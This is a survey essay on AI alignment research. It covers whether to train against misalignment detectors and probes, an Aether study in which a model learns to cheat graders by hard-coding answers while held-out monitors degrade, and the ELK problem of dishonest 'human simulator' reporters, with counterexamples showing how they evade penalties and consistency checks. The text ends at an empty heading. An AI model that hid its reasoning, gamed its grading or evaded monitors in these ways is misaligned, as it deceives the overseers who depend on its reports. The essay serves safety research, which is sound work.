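*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post from March 2025, argues that discarding every model that fails the detector differs from training on it in more than speed, though both select for models that pass. In the post's example, a developer has a list of training methods, only one in ten of which produces an aligned model, meaning one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. But every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes.

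If the developer penalises failing the test during training, a misaligned model probably shifts to a similar model that passes but is still misaligned, so the chance of getting an aligned model stays at about 10%. The post describes this as an intuition about how training behaves, not a mathematical result. If the developer instead saves the test for the end and tries training methods at random until a model passes, the final model has a 50% chance of being aligned, which does follow from the assumptions. This takes between five and six training runs on average.

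The post compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can, so the money goes to a French speaker. The other uses the same test but advertises the prize and the sentence around the corner, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money whether or not they speak French.

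The 50% figure depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently, and a commenter doubts that they do. Alignment might be easy enough that most ideas work, or hard enough that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first attempt passes, the chance that the model is aligned is still 50%. But if the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure is as strong a sign that alignment is hard as the pass is that it is easy. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass either way, and will have an aligned model only 10% of the time.

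Passing a test also gives little assurance when few models are aligned or the test is weak. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. The author suggests combining several independent tests. In the original example, passing two independent tests of the same quality would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%.

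*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to this post and rejects both always holding a test back and always training on it. Its author argues that some tests are hard to fake early in training and easy to fake later. Such a test would be nearly useless for judging the finished model, but training on it early might still shape the model's values before they settle. If a test is good and the developer can afford several training runs, the author recommends using some runs only to learn which training methods to abandon. The author also warns that training can make a test worse than useless, so that misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. In the earlier calculation, that would happen if the detector caught fewer than 5% of deceptive models.

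### If one detector fails

The loss would be smaller if other internal tools kept working, as Neel Nanda hopes. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he suggests that non-linear probes might still work when linear ones fail. If all probes fail, developers might still have activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Detectors for other concepts might also be unaffected. He acknowledges that all of these tools might turn out to be fragile.

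One critic in that discussion replies that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the earlier stages that produced it, first the written reasoning and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is no earlier stage left to check. This is a good answer to Nanda's charge that critics hold internals to a higher standard than behaviour, although it is weaker if some readings of the activations stay reliable.

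The same critic expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. If training on a detector seemed to stop models from exploiting flaws in their grading, companies would use it even if they had no other detector they trusted. Nanda replies that demonstrating obfuscation would be easy, and that he would probably assign a trainee to do it. He thinks persuading companies would be harder, because critics would have to show either that the technique fails at its purpose or that it breaks a tool people need. He says that internal readings have not yet proved important for much beyond detecting misuse.

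Critics' main precedent is a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought could teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving. The analogy with activations may fail, because a model can carry out a computation without writing it down, but the computation still takes place in its activations, even if a particular detector misses it. A developer can then train a new probe or read a different layer, whereas no new monitor can recover text that the model never wrote. But activations may be riskier to train on in another respect, because people can read a chain of thought and may notice when it becomes strange, while nobody can tell that something is missing by looking through thousands of numbers.

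Researchers can measure whether other detectors still work after a model is trained against one set. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, against one set of probes and then testing whether independently trained probes still detect toxic text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that developers need some test they don't train on, and that they shouldn't train on "anything remotely similar to it either". His requirement is less strict than Mowshowitz's rule, but developers can follow it only if they can tell which tests are similar.

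*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a study from Aether Research, suggests that a detector can become less accurate even when it is kept out of training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming tasks that it could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. In runs where the model did not cheat, its score levelled off at about 60% of the maximum, so cheating could raise it. In most runs, the researchers subtracted one detector's suspicion score from the reward and tracked five other detectors that played no part in training. Two of the six detectors were probes. The other four used a weaker or a stronger language model to judge either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The probes read a frozen copy of the original Qwen, so any loss in their accuracy came from changes in the text.

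To measure how well each detector separated cheating from honest work, the researchers used

d′ = (average suspicion of cheating − average suspicion of honest work) ÷ standard deviation

Training against a probe reduced d′, a measure of how well a detector tells cheating from honest work, for all the language-model monitors, possibly by more than it did for the other probe. Training against the weaker monitors harmed the probes, and in one such run both probes lost all ability to distinguish cheating from honest work. Training against the stronger monitor, which the model rarely fooled, made most of the other detectors better at it. One of the stronger monitors fell from a d′ of 3.75 to 1.25. Given one cheating and one honest answer, its chance of picking out the cheating one fell from 99.6% to 81%.

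These results come from one model in one environment, often with few runs, and the researchers warn against relying on any single number. They think a company that trains against language-model monitors and tests with probes will often be fine. They also found that a detector's scores can drift down while it still ranks cheating above honest work, and the developer can then fix it by lowering the threshold for suspicion. Checking held-out detectors several times during training would catch some failures early. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training in response to those checks is gradually training on the held-out detectors.

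In the study, training on one detector sometimes damaged quite different ones, which weakens Nanda's hope that the remaining tools will survive. The results also weaken the case for a simple ban on using internal readings in training. A developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule and penalises a model only for suspicious-looking answers may still damage a probe that was never used in training. Most of the detectors became slightly less accurate even in runs with no penalty.

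### Beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts the critics' argument as it applies to language models but defends a different use of internal readings. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he writes that straightforward training of language models on internal readings is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless people one day understand models well enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely.

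Byrnes continues to study training on internal readings because of human compassion. Just believing that a friend is suffering can distress people, even if the friend is far away. From this, Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activity inside a person's learned model of the world. If so, evolution has already built a system that trains on internal readings, and it works well enough for many people to care about their friends.

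He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. People can expect something without wanting it and want something without expecting it, and he holds that the brain stores and updates the two in different ways. In a simplified version of his model, a thought or plan corresponds to a list of numbers b on the belief side, and desire gives it a score:

desire = w · b

Here w is a list of learned weights, and a positive score means that the plan seems good. Prediction errors update the system that produces b, while rewards update w. An internal reading of b can therefore change the reward, and through it which plans score well, without directly changing the beliefs being read. Byrnes summarises this as "the loop doesn't close". In a language model, by contrast, the same weights produce both what the model represents and what it does, so a penalty can change the activations that the detector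 relies on.

Goodfire computed its rewards from a frozen copy of the model. This also prevents training on the reward from changing the internals being read, but only because the copy is no longer the model in training. Byrnes's arrangement would read the beliefs of the system itself, and those beliefs would keep improving through prediction.

On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction that narrows the claim. Nothing in his design pushes the system to invent a deceptive plan that avoids the detector. But if the system happens to try one, that plan earns a higher reward than a detected one would, and the system becomes more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly avoids detection might also earn some reward, and the system could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training applied to a language model, because the reward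 can't directly reshape the system's beliefs.

One commenter suggests that the human version works because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that a person can keep that picture accurate and still stop reacting to it. For example, people who find eye contact overwhelming may learn to avoid whatever triggers the reaction while still understanding that somebody is angry with them. So by his account the brain's arrangement often fails, and he is open to the possibility that it won't work for advanced AI at all.

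It is also unclear how to build this with current models. Another commenter proposes gradient routing, which confines particular training updates to chosen parts of a network. The developer would use rewards based on internal readings to update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable.

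### Conditions instead of a ban

Several other proposals try to specify when training on a detector can go wrong. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* attributes the danger to repetition. Training for capability creates bad behaviours, training on the detector removes the ones it catches, and more training for capability creates new ones. After many rounds, the behaviours that remain are those the detector misses. The post therefore recommends training on internal readings once, with no training for capability afterwards. This would stop the repeated selection, but one round can still reward evasion, especially if gradients pass through the detector. The developer would still need a separate check on the result.

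People disagree about whether it is riskier to put a probe in the loss or in the reward. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* considers the reward safer, but a commenter under Nanda's essay guesses the reverse. The commenter thinks gradients through a probe would most likely defeat only that probe, whereas a model that learned through rewards not to trigger it might have learned something that defeats other probes too. Nanda replies that he doesn't know how easily either method breaks a probe and would like someone to find out.

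Nanda also speculates that using internal readings purely to make a model more capable would do much less damage to later safety checks than using them to make it safe. If he is right, the most tempting safety applications are also the most likely to damage those checks. For example, training a model to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's language and culture, creates little pressure to hide anything a lie detector measures, but training it not to exploit flaws in its grading might weaken detectors of deception in general.

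A commenter under Byrnes's essay describes a way for a model to learn from rewards without giving it anything to evade. An automated process improves the model's written instructions and leaves its weights alone. At the end, people read the instructions and accept them, edit them or start again. The model gets no feedback on whether people approve of what it is learning until the process is over, and the instructions have to be clear enough for the model to follow. This works only as long as people can understand the instructions as well as the model can.

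*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, favors using some imperfect measures of alignment in training, and perhaps many. It also considers alternatives, such as using alignment methods that need no supervision or writing the desired goals directly into the model. Writing goals in directly would avoid training on imperfect measures, but it would require a much deeper understanding of the model's internals than a working lie detector does.

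## Penalising computation: the proposal and its counterexamples

Training on a detector requires first finding out which activations accompany a lie. Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid this step by penalising a model for some measurable property of its computation, such as how long it takes, so that answering honestly would be the way to score well with the smallest penalty. They examined five kinds of penalty and, for each, found a possible case in which it fails, although they considered some of the failures much less conclusive than others.

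### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI operates the machinery because the vault's owner can't. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor. A separate model, trained on human judgements, rates the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best rating.

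Some action sequences lead to a good video by keeping the diamond safe, while others lead to the same video by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A person watching the video can't tell which happened. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the video in the second case without taking the picture into account, so its activations probably contain the fact that somebody has tampered with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such facts when people ask.

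The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano notes that many researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this to work.

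To show how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows between them to show which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person's network has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". At least two reporters would then fit the training data:

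- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

If a picture hides an empty pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

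The ELK report considers several kinds of better training data and concludes that data alone would not be enough. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the results. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, would fit those labels too. AI assistants could teach people more about how the vault works, but gradient descent may discover useful facts far more efficiently than any process that has to explain them to people. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues then turned to regularisers.

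### Breaking the tie

Each of their regularisers adds a cost to the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × cost

Suppose both reporters have an answer loss of 0.20, and the translator uses 3 units of computation while the simulator uses 5. With λ at 0.1, their total losses are 0.50 and 0.70, so training favours the translator. The same is true for any positive λ, because the answer losses are equal and the translator uses less computation.

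Mistakes in the labels can make training favour the simulator. A simulator that copies them might have an answer loss of 0.15. With λ at 0.1, the translator still has the lower total loss, 0.50 against 0.65, but with λ at 0.01 the simulator does, 0.20 against 0.23. Making λ very large doesn't solve this, because the reporter that uses the least computation gives the same answer to every question. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside, but suggest that developers could identify the few examples that push training towards the simulator, then relabel or discard them.

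The idea grew out of an attempt to count how much information each kind of reporter needs. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano imagines a model whose knowledge of the world takes about a trillion bits to write down. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because the model needs rules for translating its concepts into human language. Predicting what people would answer takes only 1,000 more, because the model already understands people and only has to identify the relevant prediction. Favouring shorter descriptions would therefore select the model that predicts human answers over the honest one.

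Christiano's remedy was to make honesty "pay for itself". Training would first specify half of the world model and both ways of answering. It would then fill in the other half, including everything about how people behave, on the condition that the two ways of answering agree on a set of reliable examples. By his estimate, only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of human behaviour would satisfy the condition, so imposing it saves 10,000 bits:

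(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The model that only predicts people uses the same amount of computation, so the best result is a tie. To favour honesty, the post adds a more careful labelling process and what Christiano calls a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". A follow-up based on work with him, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies many problems with the scheme and patches some of them.

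Another of his 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, described a harder version of the problem. Even if the model has no other reason to predict people, copying their reasoning may be simpler than honestly translating its own understanding into theirs. Both require a description of how people understand the world, but translating also requires the correspondence between that understanding and the model's own, which could be very complicated. The ELK report superseded this post and concentrates on the harder version.

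The report also sets a demanding standard for training methods. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. If the case is coherent, the method counts as a failure, however unlikely the case is. A counterexample therefore shows that a penalty can't guarantee honesty for every possible predictor, but it gives little evidence of how often the penalty would work on the networks that developers build.

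### Complexity

A developer could penalise the amount of information in the reporter, for instance through a penalty on large weights. This should favour the translator, because it only has to locate each concept inside the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, including how every concept relates to every other. The translator's advantage should grow if the developer trains a separate reporter for a single question, because even a simulator that only answers questions about diamonds needs most of the human model.

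However, the simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as the fields that make up atoms, the rules for finding a person in that representation could be longer than a description of how people reason. The argument sets no limit on their length.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and who recognise a few types of object by how they behave, such as one that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. To report where an object is, the translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the size of the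 object. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

### Computation time

Penalising computation time seems more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the whole video, while the translator can look up the answer because the predictor has already computed what is happening.

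But looking up the answer can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the answer to a simple question may depend on very many of them. Suppose the simulator always needs a million operations to answer a question, while the translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one operation each. Both have an answer loss of 0.20, and the developer adds a penalty of 0.1 for every million operations. With 100 million variables, the translator needs 100,000 operations and has a total loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the simulator. With a billion variables, the two reporters have the same total loss. With ten billion, the translator needs ten million operations and its total loss rises to 1.20, so training favours the simulator. Changing λ would not change the number of variables at which the two losses are equal, because λ multiplies both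 operation counts.

The example assumes that the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, which may be wrong. Exact inference in a realistic model of the world is intractable, so the simulator can only approximate it as well as the available computation allows. If the training questions are hard enough, a simulator that does more inference gets more of them right. The simulator has to do this inference itself, while the translator can reuse the predictor's, which the developer doesn't count as part of the reporter's computation. The amount of inference the translator avoids may grow as predictors get larger.

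To add this to the example, suppose that on harder questions the simulator must perform extra operations equal in number to 1% of the predictor's variables. The table gives the total losses.

| Variables in the predictor | Translator | Simulator, easy questions | Simulator, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 10 billion | 1.20 | 0.30 | 10.30 |

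With hard questions, the translator has the lower computation penalty at every predictor size. The same reuse helps it much less under a complexity penalty, because it can save at most the length of the human model, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes.

The counterexample is that the training questions may not be hard enough. The simulator only has to solve the difficult inference problems that affect its score, and these favour the translator only if the translator gets them right. Suppose a person encrypts a message in front of the camera and later asks the reporter what it said. The person knows the answer, so the label is correct, and a simulator can't work it out from the video. But the predictor can't break the code either, so neither reporter can answer the question and it gives neither an advantage.

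A useful dataset would need questions that people can label correctly, that the predictor already answers while making its predictions, and that a simulator could answer only with much more work. Translation would also have to save more time than any other improvement to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and wrote that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They would also have been satisfied if the fastest reporter used translation as only one of its methods, because training would then have discovered how to translate, which they considered the hardest part.

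### What counts as slow in a transformer

The ELK report's sample code measures how long the reporter takes to run. As the report points out, this works only if the reporter's weights control its running time, and in most current language models they barely do. These models are transformers, which pass every token through the same stack of layers, so the work per token rises somewhat with the length of the text but hardly depends on its meaning. A transformer that answers "yes" by translating performs almost exactly as many operations as an identical one that answers "yes" by simulating a person. Penalising operations adds the same amount to both losses, so they remain tied.

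A developer therefore has to count something else, and the easiest choice is the number of tokens the model writes before it finishes its answer. This would capture a simulation that the model writes out, but nothing that happens inside its layers. A false "yes" takes one token, just like a true one, and an honest answer with a careful explanation takes more. Token counts also come from the output, so a penalty on them isn't really feedback on internal computation.

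Another option is to find the layer at which the answer becomes readable. Christiano and colleagues suggest attaching a question-answering output to every layer and preferring answers that come from early ones, or using a network that can vary how many layers it runs. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a translated answer becomes readable at layer 25 and a simulated one at layer 40. A penalty per layer would then favour translation. But it would ignore how much work each layer does in parallel, so a wide but shallow simulation would receive only a small penalty. If the extra output is itself a powerful network, it may compute the answer instead of reading it, so the developer has to penalise its computation as well. As with any probe, finding the answer at a layer doesn't show that the model uses it.

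The depth of unwritten serial steps is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before and the model writes nothing in between. In a transformer with 60 layers, a chain can pass through at most 60 layers before the model has to write a token, from which the chain can continue. A simulation that needs 200 layers' worth of dependent steps would therefore have to leave some trace in the text, although the trace might not be understandable. This measure also misses parallel work and shortcuts, since training can replace a long calculation with a pattern that the model recognises in one step. It is difficult to apply as well, because the number of layers gives only an upper limit, and finding the actual chain requires knowing which parts of the computation depend on which.

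The SmartVault argument is about the total work behind an answer, which none of these measures captures directly. A separate question is whether dishonest answers take more work by any of these measures, in people or in language models.

### Stopping early

The predictor finishes the video last, after it has computed the events that the camera records. A reporter that relies on the video is therefore suspect, and a developer could penalise each reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The penalty would also have to cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the earliest variables and recompute everything else.

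Suppose the predictor works through an evening in 100 steps. At step 70, a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen may rip later. The translator can report the theft at step 70, but the simulator has to wait until step 100, because what a person will believe depends on whether the screen rips. In this case, a penalty on computation favours the honest translator over the simulator.

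In the counterexample, the robber tampers with the camera at step 40, leaving no clue that could ever be found, and decides only later whether to take the diamond. At step 40 nobody can know whether the diamond will be safe, but a person watching the video is already certain to think it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact answers "yes" at step 40 and skips the computation for the remaining steps. Training can select this shortcut if it ever saves time during training.

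Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 prize contest proposed penalising the reporter instead for the number of activations it reads. The center's *ELK prize results* gives nearly the same counterexample to this, because predicting what a person will believe may require fewer activations than determining the truth. A developer could also restrict the reporter to a fixed set of activations for each question, but this works only if the predictor always keeps the same kind of fact in the same place, which it might not do if it stores a running list of statements. Giving many reporters different random subsets also fails if every subset large enough for translation is large enough for simulation.

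### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. It might determine whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged the variables, the test would give meaningless answers. A simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way. A developer could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. The ELK report suggests estimating this number by searching for a simpler predictor that is also consistent with the reporter's answers.

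A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by checking a random part of the predictor against a stored description before it answers. If the part matches, the reporter simulates a person, and otherwise it outputs nonsense, so it works with exactly one predictor. The stored description may be short even if the predictor is huge, just as a few physical laws can govern an enormous number of atoms.

Some contestants suggested also penalising any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce a scrambled version of the dishonest reporter, and that converting it would be as hard as building a new simulator.

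### Consistency across inputs

The simulator optimises each answer to be convincing by itself, so its answers may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose that a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, is the first step in an attack on the camera. After this action, the predictor gives a 49% chance that tampering will make the diamond look safe and a 1% chance that the vault will successfully protect it, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand what the action does, and would give tampering and successful protection a 1% chance each.

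When the diamond looks safe, the simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations. It reports each about 25% of the time but almost never reports both. If the two reports were independent, it would give both about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the reports were independent. A developer could penalise the simulator's odd correlation without knowing which reporter was right about any single case.

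Such checks could also increase the computation that simulation requires. The reporter has no information about which other inputs the developer will compare with the current one, so it may need a story that holds up across an enormous number of them, and honesty might then be the easiest way to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues compare this setup with a result in complexity theory that a questioner with little computing power can verify far more by questioning two witnesses separately than by questioning one.

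The counterexample is a reporter that starts with the simulator's answers and adjusts them until the correlations look right. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. That might take only a model slightly better than the human one, rather than the many runs of the predictor it seems to require. If the human model has size N, the better one 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N, the reporter could run the better model thousands of times with less computation than translating would take. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give translation a large advantage.

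### The prize proposals

The essay *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the general idea as finding structural differences between calculating what happened in order to report it and inferring how an observer perceives it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Karnofsky, who later that year suggested penalising computation time, was among the winners. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published so far, but ARC had a further counterexample for each of the main groups of proposals.

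| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Use that state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the video |
| Penalise a reporter whose computation would help to predict people | Scramble the simulation so that nothing else can use it |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | Encode information in details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
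| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compress it by simulating a person and keeping only what the person would believe |
| Change the predictor's state to match a different answer, then check whether later answers make sense | Recognise the change and describe what a person would expect to follow from it |

Several entries in the table assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If translation takes little computation in real networks, those counterexamples don't apply. Others need additional assumptions. For compression, ARC admitted that the dishonest method might take too much computation to be practical, and expected the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

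Another proposal is to penalise abrupt changes in the answers given about similar situations. Suppose that a robber repeatedly puts a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time, until the movement fits between two frames and disappears from the video. The translator's answer barely changes between the last two attempts, while the simulator's switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. To penalise such jumps, a developer would need a way to measure similarity, and distance between the predictor's activations may not work. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

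Contestants also proposed training a series of gradually larger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next. With a small predictor, translation may incur the smallest penalty, and each later update to the translator might then incur a smaller penalty than switching to simulation. This resembles the argument for training a model to be honest before it has learned to deceive well. The proposal fails if a predictor acquires a new way of representing the world, such as tracking moving objects in the Game of Life instead of cells. The reporter must then learn to translate the new representation all at once, and adding a simulator for it may incur a smaller penalty. The reporter could end up honest about some of what the predictor represents and dishonest about the rest.

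### A theorem about training on behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables, joined by arrows, that include an agent's decisions and the reward it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable when it decides. All other variables are latent for that decision. The developers can't observe everything either, so the reward can't depend directly on facts hidden from them.

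In this framework, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the agent considers no other value more likely:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every possible value ŷ

The probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an agent that is capable enough and observes enough is honest exactly when its answers are true. This suggests developers could train honesty by rewarding true answers.

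Their main theorem shows why this isn't enough. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training, but would miss subtle faults in some other programs. An agent that predicts whether a program is correct earns the same reward throughout training as an agent that predicts what the engineer will say. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every agent that earns the highest possible reward predicts the engineer.

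The main theorem formalises the reason for the penalties in the ELK report. It doesn't rule them out, because a developer who penalises computation is no longer indifferent between agents that behave alike. The theorem shows that the training method doesn't exclude the dishonest agent, not that this agent is likely. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, a penalty can help only by making the agent give up some reward, as in the earlier example where the simulator copied the errors.

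Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This removes the need for translation, which is why honesty takes more computation in the ELK report's counterexamples, yet the two agents still get the same reward. A penalty on computation would probably have its best chance of working here, because an honest agent has almost nothing to translate. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they list feedback based on interpretability among the methods they would like researchers to test.

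### What remained open

Christiano and colleagues did not regard their counterexamples as proof that penalties fail. They at first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that is lower for the translator than for the simulator. By the end, they had several methods that could handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

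Christiano and colleagues were most optimistic about combining methods. Penalties on time and on late variables, together with consistency checks, might force even a dishonest reporter to learn to translate, as the reporter that stops early must do whenever it can't find a shortcut. If people could identify the shortcuts, they could remove them and keep the translator. This would require training to produce its results in a form that people can use, which might take a lot of resources. They thought they could plausibly improve the penalties enough for this to work, but put the chance below 50%.

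Another idea was to specify only part of the translator. A developer might not know how a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks represents a diamond, but could say that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and let training search for something in the predictor that fits. A few such facts might be enough to identify the right representation, and they would take far less information to specify than a full model of human thinking. But it is hard to define the search so that it excludes the simulator, because the simulator's representation of a diamond also fits everything people believe about diamonds.

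All of this concerns predictors that reason fairly simply. A real network might also train smaller models within itself or search for plans, and those parts could hold knowledge that a reporter for the whole network can't translate. Christiano and colleagues could not say how much difficulty this would add. They wrote that the mismatch between human concepts and the predictor's might be half of the remaining difficulty, or only 5%.

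## Building networks whose mechanisms can be read

Christiano and colleagues designed their penalties to favour honesty without anyone having to understand the network. Other researchers want training to make the network understandable first, so that developers could reward or penalise the mechanism behind an answer instead of a probe score or an operation count that may only correlate with it. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks one benefit of good transparency tools is that they allow feedback on the process that produced an output as well as on the output. With the two program-checkers, a developer would look for the part that estimates the reviewer's verdict and see whether it affects the report.

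### A network as an algorithm

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), called this goal mechanistic transparency in a blog post, which CHAI announced in June 2018 in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. This requires tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal description of an algorithm, which developers can understand without running the network. The pseudocode can contain large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each step has its own pseudocode. The smallest pieces should be simple enough for someone to work out with pen and paper within an hour.

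The description also has to be faithful. If developers keep replacing each step with its own pseudocode until no steps are left to expand, they should get back the original network or one so similar that the differences don't matter. But faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a description that only divides a 256-layer image classifier into its first and last 128 layers is faithful, but it doesn't explain how the classifier works. A useful description would show how the network combines edges into floppy ears, then uses ears and textures to classify the picture.

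Recovering a network's algorithm is more ambitious than explaining a single output. Such an explanation might identify the lines of code that led a checker to call a program safe, but it wouldn't show what the checker does with other programs. The algorithm covers those too, including programs with faults that a reviewer would miss.

Ordinary training doesn't favour algorithms that people can follow. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add two-digit numbers. The model spread information about each token across every position in the text, which made even this simple algorithm extremely hard to recover. The paper argues for putting constraints that favour interpretability directly into training. Filan proposes the same in *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*, and hopes developers can regularise models for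 transparency with little or no loss of performance.

### Penalties on structure

One option is to encourage sparsity by penalising the number of nonzero weights. Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count unchanged. Researchers therefore penalise a smooth approximation of the count, or enforce a limit on it throughout training.

Another option is to favour modules, groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A standard measure, the n-cut, is the strength of the connections leaving each group divided by the total connection strength of the group's neurons, summed over all groups. If two groups each have a total strength of 20, and connections of strength 2 run between them, the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the connections between them have strength 10, it is 1.

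*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measured how cleanly small image classifiers divide into groups of neurons after many of their connections are removed. The networks often divided into four groups more cleanly than any of 320 random rearrangements of their weights, but they were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) added a penalty that favours separable groups and obtained more modular networks with little loss of accuracy.

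A developer can also give each neuron a position in space and charge for long connections:

loss = task loss + λ × sum of (size of weight × length of connection)

The penalty multiplies each weight by the length of its connection and sums the results, so a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 at length 1 and 2 at length 4. Neurons that work together therefore tend to end up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies this penalty to reinforcement learning, then uses separate methods to find the modules and work out what they do, because a cleanly separated module can still be incomprehensible.

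### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

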